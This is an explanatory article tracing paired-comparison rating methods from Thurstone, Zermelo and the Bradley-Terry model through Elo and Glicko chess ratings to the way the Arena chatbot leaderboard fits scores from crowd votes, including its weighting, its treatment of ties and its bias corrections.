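# Elo ratings from chess to crowd-sourced chatbot leaderboards

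## How paired comparisons become a single score

A crowd-voted chatbot leaderboard is a public ranking of AI chatbots based on votes by the people who try them. The best-known one opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, was later renamed LMArena, and is now called Arena. In each contest, called a battle, a visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the answer they prefer. Visitors don't score the models, and most see only a few of them, yet the leaderboard gives each model a single score and ranks the models by it. A statistical model calculates these scores from the votes, which are recorded in the form "A beat B". This statistical model grew out of work on handwriting samples, chess tournaments and taste tests between 1927 and 1952.

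### Comparing instead of rating

A paired comparison is a judgment between two items that records only which one came out ahead, so it doesn't distinguish a slight preference from an overwhelming one. Marks out of ten could show that difference, but they need a scale that all the judges share and apply consistently. For many things no such scale exists, and one judge may give a seven where another gives a five. In *Paired Comparisons* (1982), the statistician Ralph Bradley recommended paired comparisons for experiments with no natural measuring scale. He had come to the subject through sensory testing, and he pointed out that people find it easier to judge taste, smell, color or sound when they face few items at a time and their senses do not tire.

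Asking judges to compare items instead of scoring each one also reduces noise. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone described a judge who looks at two samples of handwriting in an unusually generous mood, so both look a little better than they otherwise would. A score for either sample would reflect the mood, but a comparison mostly wouldn't, because whatever lifts both samples equally cancels out. Comparisons can introduce their own distortion, since a very fine sample can make its neighbor look worse than it would alone, but Thurstone thought this effect was slight for things as complex as handwriting.

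Thurstone's model starts from the fact that judges contradict themselves. Someone asked many times which of two nearly equal weights is heavier will not always give the same answer. Thurstone supposed that each item produces an impression that fluctuates around a typical value, following a normal distribution (a bell curve), and that the judge picks the item whose impression is higher at that moment. The better item nearly always wins when the typical values are far apart, but the worse item often wins when they are close, because the bell curves overlap.

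The model can also be used in reverse, to calculate the distance from the share of wins. In its simplest version, all items fluctuate by the same amount and independently of each other, and the distance between two items is √2 times *z*, where *z* is the point on the standard normal curve that has the observed share of wins below it. If A wins 76% of the comparisons with B, *z* is about 0.71 and the distance is about 1, in units of the standard deviation of a single item's impressions. An even split gives a distance of 0. A judge who picked A every time would show only that A is ahead, not by how much, so the method depends on people being inconsistent. *The Measurement of Value* describes how Thurstone extended the method beyond weights and handwriting to social values, such as the relative seriousness of offenses.

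### Zermelo's chess players

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo, best known for set theory, reached a very similar model from chess. His paper appeared in 1929 (some bibliographies say 1928), and his *Collected Works* (2013) include an English translation. The usual way to rank players in a tournament was, and still is, to count wins, with a draw as half a win. Zermelo accepted this method for ordering players when everyone plays everyone else equally often. But it fails when a tournament stops early and some players have played more games than others, and it is a poor measure of *how much* stronger one player is. Suppose one master and ten dilettantes all play each other once, and the master wins every game. The master has 10 wins, and the dilettantes average 4.5 each, all from games against one another. Adding more dilettantes brings the ratio closer to 2, so counting wins rates the master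 only about twice as high as players who lose to him every time.

Zermelo instead gave every player a positive number for strength and assumed that two players' chances of beating each other are in the ratio of their strengths. He then looked for the strengths that would make the actual results most probable, a method statisticians call maximum likelihood.

If player A has won 20 of 30 games against player B, the maximum likelihood estimate of A's chance of winning each game is ⅔, because that value gives the exact sequence of results its highest probability. That probability is about five and a half times what it would be if the two were equally strong, which is ½ multiplied by itself 30 times. With many players, the calculation multiplies the probabilities of all the games together and adjusts all the strengths at once until the product is as large as possible.

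According to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, this way of fitting a model was still new, and it is unclear whether Zermelo knew R. A. Fisher's papers developing it. Zermelo compared it to a technique from the theory of gases. He tried it on the New York masters' tournament of 1924, whose winner, the former world champion Emanuel Lasker, sent him an appreciative letter.

Almost nobody read the paper at first. *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes* (David and Edwards, 2001) says statisticians discovered it in the mid-1960s, though Glickman found a brief citation from 1955. By then Bradley and Milton Terry had independently published the same formula, in 1952, and the model is named after them. Arpad Elo's chess ratings, which adjust a player's number after each result, are also based on this model.

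### The Bradley-Terry formula

Write *a* and *b* for the strengths of two items A and B. The Bradley-Terry model says:

P(A beats B) = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

It is easier to work with in terms of odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of ⅔ is odds of 2 to 1, and a probability of ¾ is odds of 3 to 1. In the model, the odds that A beats B are just *a* / *b*. The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds: zero for an even contest, positive for a favorite, negative for an underdog. If an item's *score* is the logarithm of its strength, division turns into subtraction:

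log-odds(A beats B) = score of A − score of B

Most people now use this form. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* quotes a passage in which Bradley and Terry themselves advised comparing items by the logarithms.

Votes determine only the gap between two items' scores, which forecasts how often one would beat the other. A leaderboard score means nothing by itself. Adding 1,000 to every score leaves the gaps and predictions unchanged, so no number of votes could show which set of scores is right. A field of excellent chatbots and a field of terrible ones could even have identical scores. Somebody therefore has to fix the scale by convention. Zermelo made his strengths add up to 100; statisticians today often make the scores add up to zero, or set one chosen item at zero.

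Bradley's figures from a taste test show what a fit looks like on real data. Tasters made 372 comparisons among four versions of a product, and the fitted strengths, scaled to add up to 1, came out at 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. Here is how the first version did against the other three:

| Opponent | Comparisons | Actual wins | Wins the model expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2 | 140 | 28 | 24.1 |
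| Version 3 | 54 | 15 | 17.3 |
| Version 4 | 57 | 23 | 24.5 |
| All | 251 | 66 | 66 |

Expected and actual wins differ in each pairing, but the totals match. Zermelo had already shown that they must match for every competitor at the maximum likelihood solution.

Versions 3 and 4 never met in this experiment, but the model can still forecast their result because both had met versions 1 and 2. Version 3's forecast chance of winning is 0.229 / (0.229 + 0.143), or about 62%. Without a chain of comparisons linking two items, the model couldn't make a forecast. If two groups of items had plenty of votes within each group but none between them, shifting all the scores in one group up or down by any amount would fit the votes equally well, so a ranking of the combined field would be arbitrary.

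A chain of comparisons is necessary, but it isn't quite enough to give every item a finite score. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, give the full condition, which the mathematician Lester Ford stated in 1957: however one divides the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten some item in the other at least once. Zermelo's master fails this test. He beat everybody and lost to nobody, so the results become more probable the stronger he is, and the fit pushes his strength relative to the others up without limit. One more game, in which he loses to a dilettante, would bring it back to a finite value. (Glickman notes another way out, which is to start from a prior assumption about how strengths are distributed and let the results revise it.)

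### The product rule

The formula requires odds to multiply along a chain of comparisons, or equivalently score gaps to add, so it can forecast results for pairs that never met. For example, if A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at odds of 3 to 1, then giving C a strength of 1 means B has a strength of 3 and A has a strength of 6. The odds that A beats C must therefore be 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%.

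This is the product rule. Hamilton and colleagues trace it to a 1955 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. They also give it in a form that R. Duncan Luce and Patrick Suppes used in 1965, in which the results "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" are exactly as probable as the reverse, "B beats A, C beats B, A beats C". In the example, both probabilities are 1 in 14. Good also argued the converse, that if each item has a single strength and odds multiply along chains, the Bradley-Terry formula follows. Luce's choice axiom extends the idea from pairs to larger sets of options by requiring that the odds of choosing one item over another stay the same whatever other items are available.

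People's preferences need not follow the rule that odds multiply. The rule is attractive mainly because it is simple and makes good use of limited data, and Hamilton and colleagues gently mock one author who thought a version of it "the one and only one correct way" to compare teams. With the same two starting results, Thurstone's model puts A's chance against C at about 86.5%, compared with 85.7% under Bradley-Terry. Hamilton and colleagues, like Bradley, report that the two models usually fit data almost equally well, so the choice of curve matters very little. The models' shared assumption that each item sits at one point on one line matters much more.

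Under this formula, once the number of times each pair meets is fixed, the scores depend only on each item's total number of wins. If the votes include one win for A over B, one for B over C and one for C over A, reversing all three leaves every item's total unchanged, and therefore every score. This means the scores can't be used to tell whether the votes contain cycles like this one. Finding them requires checking the votes pair by pair.

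### What the formula takes for granted

Assigning one score per item greatly simplifies the comparisons. A hundred chatbots make 4,950 pairs, each of which could have its own odds, but the model describes them all with 99 free numbers. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, point to rock-paper-scissors as a case where no set of scores can work, since each option beats one rival and loses to the other. In food and consumer testing, however, Bradley usually found that the model fitted well. Where it didn't, one of the items often had some characteristic that the others lacked. Chatbots are arguably more varied than recipes, and the prompt changes from battle to battle, so his findings may not apply to them.

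The model also gives each item the same score for every judge. In 1927 Thurstone thought it safe to pool a group's judgments so long as the group "is not split in some curious way with prejudices" for or against some feature of the items. Bradley and Terry's paper contains a small example of such a split. Two judges tasted roast pork from pigs on three different diets and compared each pair of diets five times. One judge gave the three diets 1, 7 and 7 wins, and the other gave them 7, 5 and 3. The pooled totals are 8, 12 and 10, a spread that chance could easily produce, so the pooled votes alone would suggest that diet made no detectable difference. Bradley's analysis shows that diet did matter and that the judges disagreed about which diets were better.

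Finally, the votes have to be independent. Zermelo multiplied the probabilities of separate games together, which is valid only if, once the strengths are known, the result of one game doesn't help predict another. Fifty votes from one person with a fixed taste, or from fifty people who have just read the same enthusiastic review, carry less information than fifty unconnected votes, but the formula gives them the same weight. Fang and colleagues add that the standard theory also assumes the choice of which items to compare does not depend on their strengths.

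## Elo's chess system

The US Chess Federation adopted Arpad Elo's rating system in 1960, and the World Chess Federation, known by its French initials FIDE, followed in 1970. Elo was a Hungarian-born physics professor in Milwaukee and a strong player. FIDE's *Anniversary of Arpad Elo* credits him with eight Wisconsin state championships. He needed ratings that could be updated as thousands of people kept playing and their strength changed, whereas Zermelo had wanted to evaluate a finished tournament.

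### The system Elo replaced

Since 1950 the US federation had used a system devised by the chess organizer Kenneth Harkness. It gave a player a performance rating for each tournament. In events of up to nine games, this was the average rating of the opponents, plus 50 points for every win and minus 50 for every loss. A player's new rating was the average of the last four performance ratings.

Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, pointed out that under this formula a strong player could lose points with a perfect score. If a player rated 2400 beats five opponents who average 1900, the performance rating is 1900 + 250 = 2150, which pulls the player's average down. A player rated 1400 who loses all five games to opponents averaging 2000 gets 2000 − 250 = 1750, and the average goes up. Elo traced such results to an unstated assumption in formulas of this type, that a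 player is equally likely to perform at any level within a fixed range and never performs outside it, which is not true of any real player.

In 1959 the federation's president, Jerry Spann, appointed a committee to review the ratings, with Elo as chairman. Elo reversed Harkness's approach by first deciding how performances vary and then deriving the formulas. Two Australians, György Karoly and Roger Cook, built a system on the same principles at almost the same time. FIDE later used the ratings to decide who had earned titles such as grandmaster.

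### Expected scores

Elo assumed that a player's performances follow a normal curve, as impressions do in Thurstone's model, with a standard deviation of 200 points. He chose 200 because classes of players were traditionally 200 points wide. A player rated 200 points above an opponent therefore has an expected score of 0.76, or 76% of the available points.

Most modern versions use the logistic curve instead:

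E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here *d* is the player's rating minus the opponent's. This is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale, with each player's strength equal to 10 raised to the power of rating/400. A gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. A gap of 200 means odds of √10 to 1, or about 3.16, which is again an expected score of 0.76. Elo noticed that the agreement at 200 points was a lucky accident of numbers. The curves separate only when players are badly mismatched:

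| Rating gap | Favorite's expected score, normal curve | Favorite's expected score, logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.8% | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| 300 | 85.6% | 84.9% |
| 400 | 92.1% | 90.9% |
| 600 | 98.3% | 96.9% |

At a gap of 600 rating points, the underdog's expected score is nearly twice as large on the logistic curve as on the normal curve. But it takes many games to tell the curves apart. Elo calculated that over 100 games between players 400 rating points apart, the two forecasts would differ by about 1.2 game points, while the standard deviation from luck alone would be 2.7. Over 1,000 games, the forecasts would differ by 11.6 game points, and the standard deviation would be 8.6.

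The US federation eventually switched to the logistic curve because lower-rated players did better than the normal curve predicted. In the 1986 edition of his book, Elo wrote that FIDE's computer programs had switched as well. But the rules that FIDE (2023) approved for use from March 2024 still include a conversion table that matches Elo's normal-curve table.

An expected score differs from the probability of winning because a draw counts as half a point. A score of 0.76 could mean 76% wins and 24% losses, or 52% wins and 48% draws, and the system treats the two the same. In the 1974 match between Anatoly Karpov and Viktor Korchnoi, 19 of the 24 games were draws. Karpov, rated 70 points higher, was expected to score 14.4 points and scored 12.5, a difference within the normal range of chance.

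Elo's larger test used 1,514 entries in the US Open tournaments of 1973 to 1975, each lasting 12 rounds. The differences between players' actual and expected totals closely followed a bell curve, with 68.7% of players within one standard deviation, close to the theoretical 68.2%. The shape is weak evidence for Elo's assumption, since totals of 12 games tend toward a bell curve whatever governs the individual games. The standard deviation is more convincing. It was 1.65 points, and luck alone would give a little under 1.73, so errors in the ratings can't have added much.

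### The update

After a game, the new rating is:

R′ = R + K(S − E)

*S* is the actual score (1, ½ or 0), and *K*, the K-factor, sets how far one result can move the rating. Suppose a player rated 1600 loses to one rated 1400. The favorite's expected score was 0.76, so at *K* = 32 the favorite's rating falls by 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points. At *K* = 10 it falls by 7.6. The winner gains the same number of points the loser loses if both have the same *K*.

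If the favorite had won, they would have gained only 7.7 points at K = 32. The game is like a fair bet, because the favorite risks 24.3 points to win 7.7, a ratio of 3.16 to 1, which matches their odds of winning. If the ratings and the curve are accurate, a player's average rating change is zero against any opponent, so they can't expect to gain by picking weak opponents or strong ones.

The update is also a small step toward the maximum likelihood fit of the Bradley-Terry model. For a single win or loss, the logarithm of the result's probability is S ln E + (1 − S) ln(1 − E). Its slope, as the player's rating changes, is:

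(ln 10 / 400) × (S − E)

Moving the rating in proportion to S − E therefore makes the result just observed more probable. This is gradient ascent, a standard method of approaching a maximum by repeatedly stepping uphill. At the maximum, each player's differences S − E add up to zero, which is Zermelo's condition that actual and expected wins match.

A full Bradley-Terry fit uses all the games together and adjusts the ratings until they fit the results as well as possible. Elo's update adjusts the ratings once after each game and never returns to that game, so the order of the results matters. Suppose two players both start at 1500, with K = 32, and each wins one game. After the first game, the winner has 1516 and the loser 1484. The loser then wins the second game, gains about 17.5 points, and finishes nearly 3 points ahead. A Bradley-Terry fit would rate them equal in either order. FIDE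 reduces the effect by calculating all of a month's games from the ratings published at the start of the month, so only the order of the months matters. Chatbot Arena began with Elo's game-by-game update.

For chess this is mostly an advantage, because recent games are better evidence of a player's current strength than old ones. When Elo had a collection of old results and no current ratings to update, he used a batch method. He gave every player the same starting rating and recalculated all the ratings until they stopped changing. FIDE's first international rating list came from this method.

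### Choosing K

Elo derived K from the number of games the old rating should count for. On his scale, K is about 800 divided by that number, so K = 32 gives the old rating the weight of 25 games and K = 10 gives it the weight of 80. He recommended 32 for the US federation, where most events were short weekend tournaments and players' strength varied widely, and 10 for established international players.

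A larger K corrects errors faster but adds noise. Against evenly matched opponents with accurate ratings, half of an error in a player's rating disappears in about 15 games at K = 32 and about 48 games at K = 10. But even if the player's strength never changed, the rating would vary with a standard deviation of about 53 points at K = 32 and 30 at K = 10, assuming no draws. The best K depends on how quickly players' strength changes, and Elo had no large database from which to measure that.

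The chess statistician Jeff Sonas and the grandmaster John Nunn disagreed publicly about the right value of K for top players. The case for raising K from 10 to 24 was that the higher value predicted results better and responded faster to changes in form. A higher K also makes ratings more volatile, which matters when a few points decide an invitation.

FIDE now uses K = 40 for a player's first 30 games, 20 for players who have not reached 2400, and 10 for those who have, even if they later drop below it. Juniors keep 40 until the end of the year in which they turn 18, as long as they stay below 2300.

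### Inflation and deflation

Ratings deflate when the same level of play earns a lower number than it used to, and inflate when it earns a higher one. Elo expected deflation. If one player gains as many points as the other loses in each game, the total in the pool changes only when people enter or leave. Most people enter as weak players and leave as stronger ones. Someone who starts at 1200 and retires at 1800 takes away 600 points that came from other players, many of whom had not become worse.

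Improving juniors cause most of the trouble because their ratings lag behind their strength. A player who faces someone underrated by 50 points loses about 0.07K rating points per game on average, a small loss that adds up over many games. In the US Open data, juniors gained an average of 18 points per tournament, while adults lost 3 and adults rated above 1700 lost 11. Elo compared the rating administrator to a central banker, who must supply new money as the economy grows. His remedies included bonus points for exceptional results and a higher K for players who were still improving.

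People have worried more about inflation in the top ratings. The average rating of the world's top 100 players was around 2550 from 1975 to 1985 and reached 2703 in July 2012. Sonas suspected inflation, but the players may have become better. Game results alone can't settle this because they determine only the gaps between ratings, so a measure from outside the pool is needed. Regan and Haworth used a strong chess program to evaluate the moves in tournament games and found little or no inflation between 1976 and 2009.

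Among lower-rated players, the problem was deflation. In 2023 Sonas reported that they were scoring well above expectation against higher-rated opponents, and FIDE changed its rules in March 2024. It raised every rating below 2000 by 40% of the distance to 2000, so a player rated 1000 moved to 1400, the new minimum. *FIDE adds rating points to more than 300 000 players* puts the number of players affected at about 350,000. Vlad Ghita, who analyzed later rating lists, reported that the average rating was still falling by about a point a month. He also found that young players in countries such as India remained underrated. People mostly play others from their own country, so few games correct the gaps between national pools.

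Under the 2024 rules, FIDE also calculates a newcomer's first rating by adding two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1800 to the player's real results. Suppose a new player wins all five games against opponents averaging 1700. From the real games alone, no finite rating would be high enough, as with Zermelo's unbeaten master. With the imaginary draws, the player has 6 points from 7 games and a rating of about 2040.

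### Protecting a rating and choosing opponents

Elo's formula changes a rating only when someone plays, so a player can protect a high rating by not playing. In 2012 Nunn proposed choosing some world championship qualifiers by rating plus a bonus for activity. Players of the card game Magic: The Gathering also avoided tournaments to protect their ratings, which was part of the reason its publisher, Wizards of the Coast, dropped Elo.

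Players can also look for overrated opponents, or for rules that depart from the fair bet. FIDE's 400-point rule, for example, treated any rating gap above 400 points as exactly 400, which limited the favorite's expected score to 0.92. A grandmaster with K = 10 therefore gained at least 0.8 points for every win, however weak the opponent.

In 2025 this led to a dispute over the Candidates Tournament, which selects the challenger for the world championship. The tournament reserved one place for the highest-rated player who had not otherwise qualified. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's top players, sought that place and played in events against much lower-rated opponents. Firstpost called this exploiting a loophole, though the rules allowed it.

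FIDE ended the 400-point rule for players rated 2650 or above from October 1, 2025. It said the change would affect about 70 grandmasters. ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* works through a game between players rated 2650 and 1900. The favorite now has an expected score of 100%, and so gains nothing for a win, drops 5 points for a draw and drops 10 for a loss. The expected score is 100% because FIDE's table, which is based on the normal curve, rounds it. The logistic curve would give 98.7%, and a win would still add about a tenth of a point.

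Some players protested. TarjeiJS reported in *FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of ‘Stealing’ Rating Points* that grandmaster Oleksandr Bortnyk accused FIDE of taking points away retroactively. FIDE denied this, according to The Express Tribune's *International Chess Federation denies retroactive rating theft* (2025). In July 2026 FIDE went further and removed the incentive. No player will qualify for the 2028 tournament by rating, according to ChessBase's *Qualification paths for 2028 Candidates* (2026).

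### Glicko: a rating with an uncertainty

Elo likened rating a player to measuring the position of a cork bobbing on water with a stick waving in the wind. He put the standard deviation of a performance rating at about 89 points after 10 games and 28 after 100. The published rating doesn't show this uncertainty, and the update formula gives an opponent's rating the same weight whether it is based on many games or only a few.

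The statistician Mark Glickman's Glicko system gives every player a second number, the rating deviation (RD), which expresses the uncertainty in the rating as a standard deviation. A player rated 1600 with an RD of 50 probably has a true strength between 1500 and 1700. A newcomer's RD starts at 350, falls as they play, and rises again if they spend time away from the game.

The RD takes over the job of K. For one game against an opponent whose rating is known precisely, the multiplier on S − E is:

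q / (1/RD² + q²E(1 − E)), where q = ln 10 / 400

The term 1/RD² measures how much is already known about the player, and the other term measures how much one game adds. Against an opponent with the same rating, a newcomer with an RD of 350 has a multiplier of about 350 and gains 175 points for a win. A regular player with an RD of 50 has a multiplier of about 14 and gains 7. If the regular player beats a newcomer with the same rating, the gain is only about 5 points, because beating someone of unknown strength is weaker evidence. One player's gain therefore no longer has to equal the other's loss.

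Chess.com uses Glicko, and Lichess uses a refinement called Glicko-2. Neither system lowers a player's rating for inactivity. Instead, the player's rating deviation (RD) grows, which shows that the rating is out of date and lets it change quickly when the player returns.

### A chess result and a vote

Elo observed that the most common rating system is the opinion poll, which can rate even commercial products. He also considered what it would take to judge chess performances directly, perhaps with a panel of experts marking every move, as in gymnastics. Chess doesn't need a panel because its rules determine the result, and a player who loses beautifully still scores zero. In an Arena battle, the visitor's preference is the result, and another visitor could read the same two answers and vote the other way without either of them having made a mistake. Unlike a surprising chess result, a surprising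 vote may therefore reflect only the voter and not the competitors.

Chess ratings also cover a narrow task. Games start from the same position and follow the same rules, and FIDE keeps separate ratings for standard, rapid and blitz chess, which differ in how long players may think. FIDE can change these categories, and it decided to let some games with 45 minutes per player, plus 30 seconds per move, count toward standard ratings in 2026. FIDE's delegates also approved plans for a separate rating for Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting position, according to ChessBase's *Main decisions of the FIDE General Assembly 2026* (2026).

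ChessBase's *Total Chess proposes unified rating system* (2026) describes a formula that would combine the standard, rapid and blitz ratings into one number. The researcher Mehmet Mars Seven developed it with the tournament organizer Norway Chess. Any such formula has to set how much each kind of chess counts. If a chatbot leaderboard uses a single score for different tasks, such as writing poems and helping with spreadsheets, how much each task counts depends on the mix of prompts that visitors happen to type.

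A chess player's skill changes. A talented child can gain hundreds of points in a year, and Elo's update is useful because old results count for less as new ones come in. A fixed version of a chatbot doesn't improve with practice or decline with age. If the voters and prompts stay similar, a vote from its first week is as informative as one from its last, so the order of the votes shouldn't affect its score.

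## How Arena turns votes into a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena opened in April 2023 as a project of LMSYS, a research group with members at UC Berkeley, Stanford and UC San Diego. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) published the first ranking about a week later in *Chatbot Arena*, covering nine open models and 4,700 votes. LMSYS's own model, Vicuna-13B, came first with a rating of 1169, and a model from Stability AI came last with 858. The project has since become a company. By November 22, 2026, its leaderboard for text conversations covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes, according to Arena (2026).

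At the time, most tests of language models were fixed lists of questions with known answers, such as the multiple-choice exam MMLU. These tests are cheap to run and easy to repeat, but a request for a short story or a business plan has no answer key. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in a paper also titled *Chatbot Arena*, added that fixed questions become less reliable over time. Once they are public, they can end up in a model's training text, which raises its score without improving its ability.

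New models were also coming out every week, so Zheng and colleagues wanted to rank each one after a fairly small number of trials, without comparing it with all the others. They had previously used GPT-4 to grade Vicuna's answers, but that didn't give them a ranking they could keep adding models to. A paired-comparison rating does, because chains of comparisons link models that haven't been compared directly.

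### One battle

A visitor asks Arena for something, such as a polite email turning down a wedding invitation. Arena sends the request to two models and shows their answers side by side, labeled only A and B. The visitor can vote at once or keep talking to both models until one seems better. In the early data that Chiang and colleagues describe, conversations averaged 1.3 exchanges, so most votes came after one exchange.

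The visitor can vote that A is better, B is better, the two are tied, or both are bad. The models' names appear as soon as the visitor votes, and a vote counts only if the visitor cast it before seeing them. Arena then draws two new models, even if the visitor stays in the same chat, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Arena also has a side-by-side mode where visitors pick the models themselves, but those votes don't count toward the leaderboard.

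In text battles, only the person who wrote the prompt votes, so each pair of answers gets one vote, with no second visitor's vote to compare it with.

Arena discards some votes before it calculates ratings. Prompts like "What is your name?" can reveal a model's identity, so Arena uses a language model to find conversations that contain them and drops those conversations. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that these conversations account for under 4% of votes. Arena also limits how many copies of the most common prompts it keeps, which removes about 10% of votes. This makes the remaining votes slightly closer to independent, as the Bradley-Terry formula requires.

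Since September 2025, Arena has also removed votes from people whose voting looks arbitrary. Chiang and colleagues had earlier proposed a test for this. It compares each of a visitor's votes with past votes on the same two models and flags the visitor if the differences add up to more than chance would explain. Such a test can flag people who click at random, but it might also flag someone with very unusual taste.

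### Dropping Elo's update

Until December 2023, Arena calculated its ratings with Elo's formula, one vote at a time. The ratings were unstable because Elo's update gives the most recent results the most influence.

For example, suppose two models both start at 1000 and meet ten times, with *K* = 32, and each wins five battles. These are the final ratings for three different orders:

| Order of results | Model A | Model B |
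|---|---|---|
| A wins the first five, B the last five | 975 | 1025 |
| B wins the first five, A the last five | 1025 | 975 |
| They alternate, starting with a win for A | 995 | 1005 |

The same ten votes can put either model 50 points ahead. A Bradley-Terry fit rates them equal in every order.

A smaller *K* reduces the problem. At *K* = 4, the first order leaves B only about 1 point ahead. But a new model then needs about 120 battles against evenly matched opponents to cover half the distance to its true rating, compared with about 15 at *K* = 32. LMSYS tried to find a *K* that was both stable and quick, but eventually settled instead on shuffling the votes into 1,000 random orders and calculating Elo ratings for each. This gave steady scores, but the margins of error from the same shuffles were too wide because they included noise from the Elo update itself.

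LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* post announcing the switch to Bradley-Terry gave two reasons why chatbots don't need Elo's method. Arena has the full record of battles, so it can fit all of them together, and most models are fixed, so old votes are as good as new ones. After the switch, the average scores and the ranking hardly changed, but the margins of error improved, and new models with few votes now had visibly wider ones.

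The assumption that models are fixed doesn't always hold, because a company can change a model it runs on its own servers without telling anyone. LMSYS had been pooling the votes for two versions of GPT-4, from March and June 2023. When it separated them, the March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152. People may have preferred the March version, but Arena's visitors and their prompts could also have changed around the time the June version replaced it, and the March version had never faced the models that arrived later. To find out, LMSYS put the March version back into battles, and it still did well in its first 1,000 new votes.

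A Bradley-Terry fit counts old votes as much as new ones, so if a model changes, Arena has to either list it as a new entry or discard the old votes. In July 2026, Arena recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four of its specialized leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onward. Arena did not give a reason in its changelog.

Despite the problems with the early method, the first ranking has held up well. All nine models are still on the leaderboard, near the bottom, with Vicuna-13B at 393rd and Stability AI's model at 427th. Their order is the same as in May 2023, except that two adjacent models have swapped places. The later scores may be partly based on the same votes, so the match is not an independent check, but 4,700 votes were evidently enough to sort models that differed by 300 points.

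### Choosing pairs and weighting votes

Arena's current method starts by choosing which models to pair. It doesn't spread votes evenly across pairs, because some comparisons are more useful than others. With 427 models there are 90,951 possible pairs, so an even spread of 9.2 million votes would give each pair about 100.

LMSYS at first paired models that it expected to be close in strength, then switched to random pairs. By 2024 it was using a rule that favored the pairs it knew least about. The chance of picking a pair was proportional to:

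√(*v* / *n*) − √(*v* / (*n* + 1))

*n* is the number of battles between the pair, and *v* is an estimate of how much their results vary. The first square root measures the current uncertainty about the pair's win rate, and the second measures the uncertainty that would remain after one more vote. If two pairs have the same *v*, but one has had 100 battles and the other 10,000, the rule makes the first pair about 1,000 times as likely to be chosen.

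Arena now uses a simpler rule to select models for battles. Public models normally have an equal chance of selection, but Arena raises the chance for new models and those near the top of the leaderboard, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). Every battle includes at least one public model, and the other may be an unreleased model that a company is testing under a code name. A model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard.

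Uneven sampling would not bias the scores if the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right, because the same set of scores would fit every pair's win rate. When it isn't, the scores can depend on how often each pair meets. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 60% of the time. If the three pairs meet equally often, all three models get the same score. If A and B meet ten times as often as each of the other pairs, the fit puts A about 60 points above B.

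Arena corrects for this by weighting each vote in inverse proportion to how often its pair comes up. If one pair meets four times as often as another, each vote on it counts a quarter as much. Chiang and colleagues chose these weights so that the scores reflect a tournament in which every pair meets equally often.

The weights give each vote more influence when a pair has few battles, so a few odd votes can move the scores. Arena introduced an improved version of the weighting in July 2025 and reported that it widened the margins of error.

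Arena states in its policy that the weights keep the scores unbiased however it chooses the pairs. Chiang and colleagues' mathematics supports this only if every pair of models has some chance of being matched. A model that Arena retired in 2023 could never be paired with one released in 2026, and weighting can't make up for the missing votes. The estimated gap between two such models depends on the chain of models linking them, and so relies on the Bradley-Terry formula describing all of them well. This matters much less near the top of the leaderboard, where most models are recent and many have been compared directly.

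### Fitting the scores

Once every vote has a weight, the program looks for the scores that make the votes most probable. For each vote, let *p* be the forecast probability that A wins, and let *h* be the result, which is 1 if A won and 0 if B won. The program maximizes the sum over all votes of:

weight × [*h* ln *p* + (1 − *h*) ln(1 − *p*)]

Apart from the weight, this is the same quantity that Elo's update increases one game at a time.

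Anyone can run this calculation, because the company released its ranking program as free software. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* announcement describes the program as the code behind all of its leaderboards. The program can also add other terms to the forecast. Arena uses some of these for style control, which separates the effect of an answer's length and formatting from the model's score.

A tie counts as half a win and half a loss, as a draw does in chess, so *h* is ½. The expression is then largest when *p* is also ½, which means that every tie pulls the two models' scores together. A vote of "both are bad" favors neither model, so it counts as a tie too. The scores therefore don't reflect the visitor's judgment of absolute quality, and two brilliant answers can have the same effect on the leaderboard as two useless ones.

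Ties are common enough to affect the ratings. Arena also publishes a text leaderboard that excludes them, and in mid-November 2026 the leading models had about 24% fewer votes on it. Suppose that in 100 battles A wins 45, B wins 31, and 24 are ties. If each tie counts as half a win, A scores 57% and leads by 49 rating points on Arena's scale. Without the ties, A scores 59% and leads by 65 rating points.

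The two versions of the leaderboard differ in much the same way. The gap between first and fourth place is 19 points with ties and 24 without. The leader's score also rises from 1526 to 1550 without ties, but only the gaps between scores matter. The top eight models are in the same order on both, so the treatment of ties affects the gaps between the top models more than their order.

Neither counting ties nor leaving them out is obviously right. Leaving them out discards evidence that two models are close. But someone who asks for the capital of France will probably vote for a tie whichever two good models answer, and that vote reflects the question more than the models. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) criticizes Arena's approach for having no real model of when ties happen.

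### Votes from ordinary chats

For most of its history, Arena counted only votes from people who had chosen to enter a battle. Conversations in direct chat, where people talk with a single model of their choice, produced no votes. In March 2026, Arena began converting 10% of direct-chat sessions into battles between two randomly chosen models. Votes from these battles have counted toward the leaderboards since May 12, 2026, and Arena planned to add the earlier ones it had collected since March.

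The new votes narrow the margins of error, and they also change what Arena measures. These battles start partway through a conversation, so the two models have to continue from earlier turns. Arena reports that the prompts tend to be longer and harder, with more coding and more detailed instructions. It drops a battle when the visitor skips the vote, so every one it counts is a clear choice between A and B. If these votes become a larger share of the total, ties will become rarer, and that alone may slightly widen the gaps between scores.

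Arena found two biases in the new votes. Visitors favored the answer on the left, and they favored models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. Arena added a term to the forecast for each bias on its text, vision, search and document leaderboards. For a converted battle, the formula is in effect:

log-odds(left model wins) = left score − right score + position term + company term

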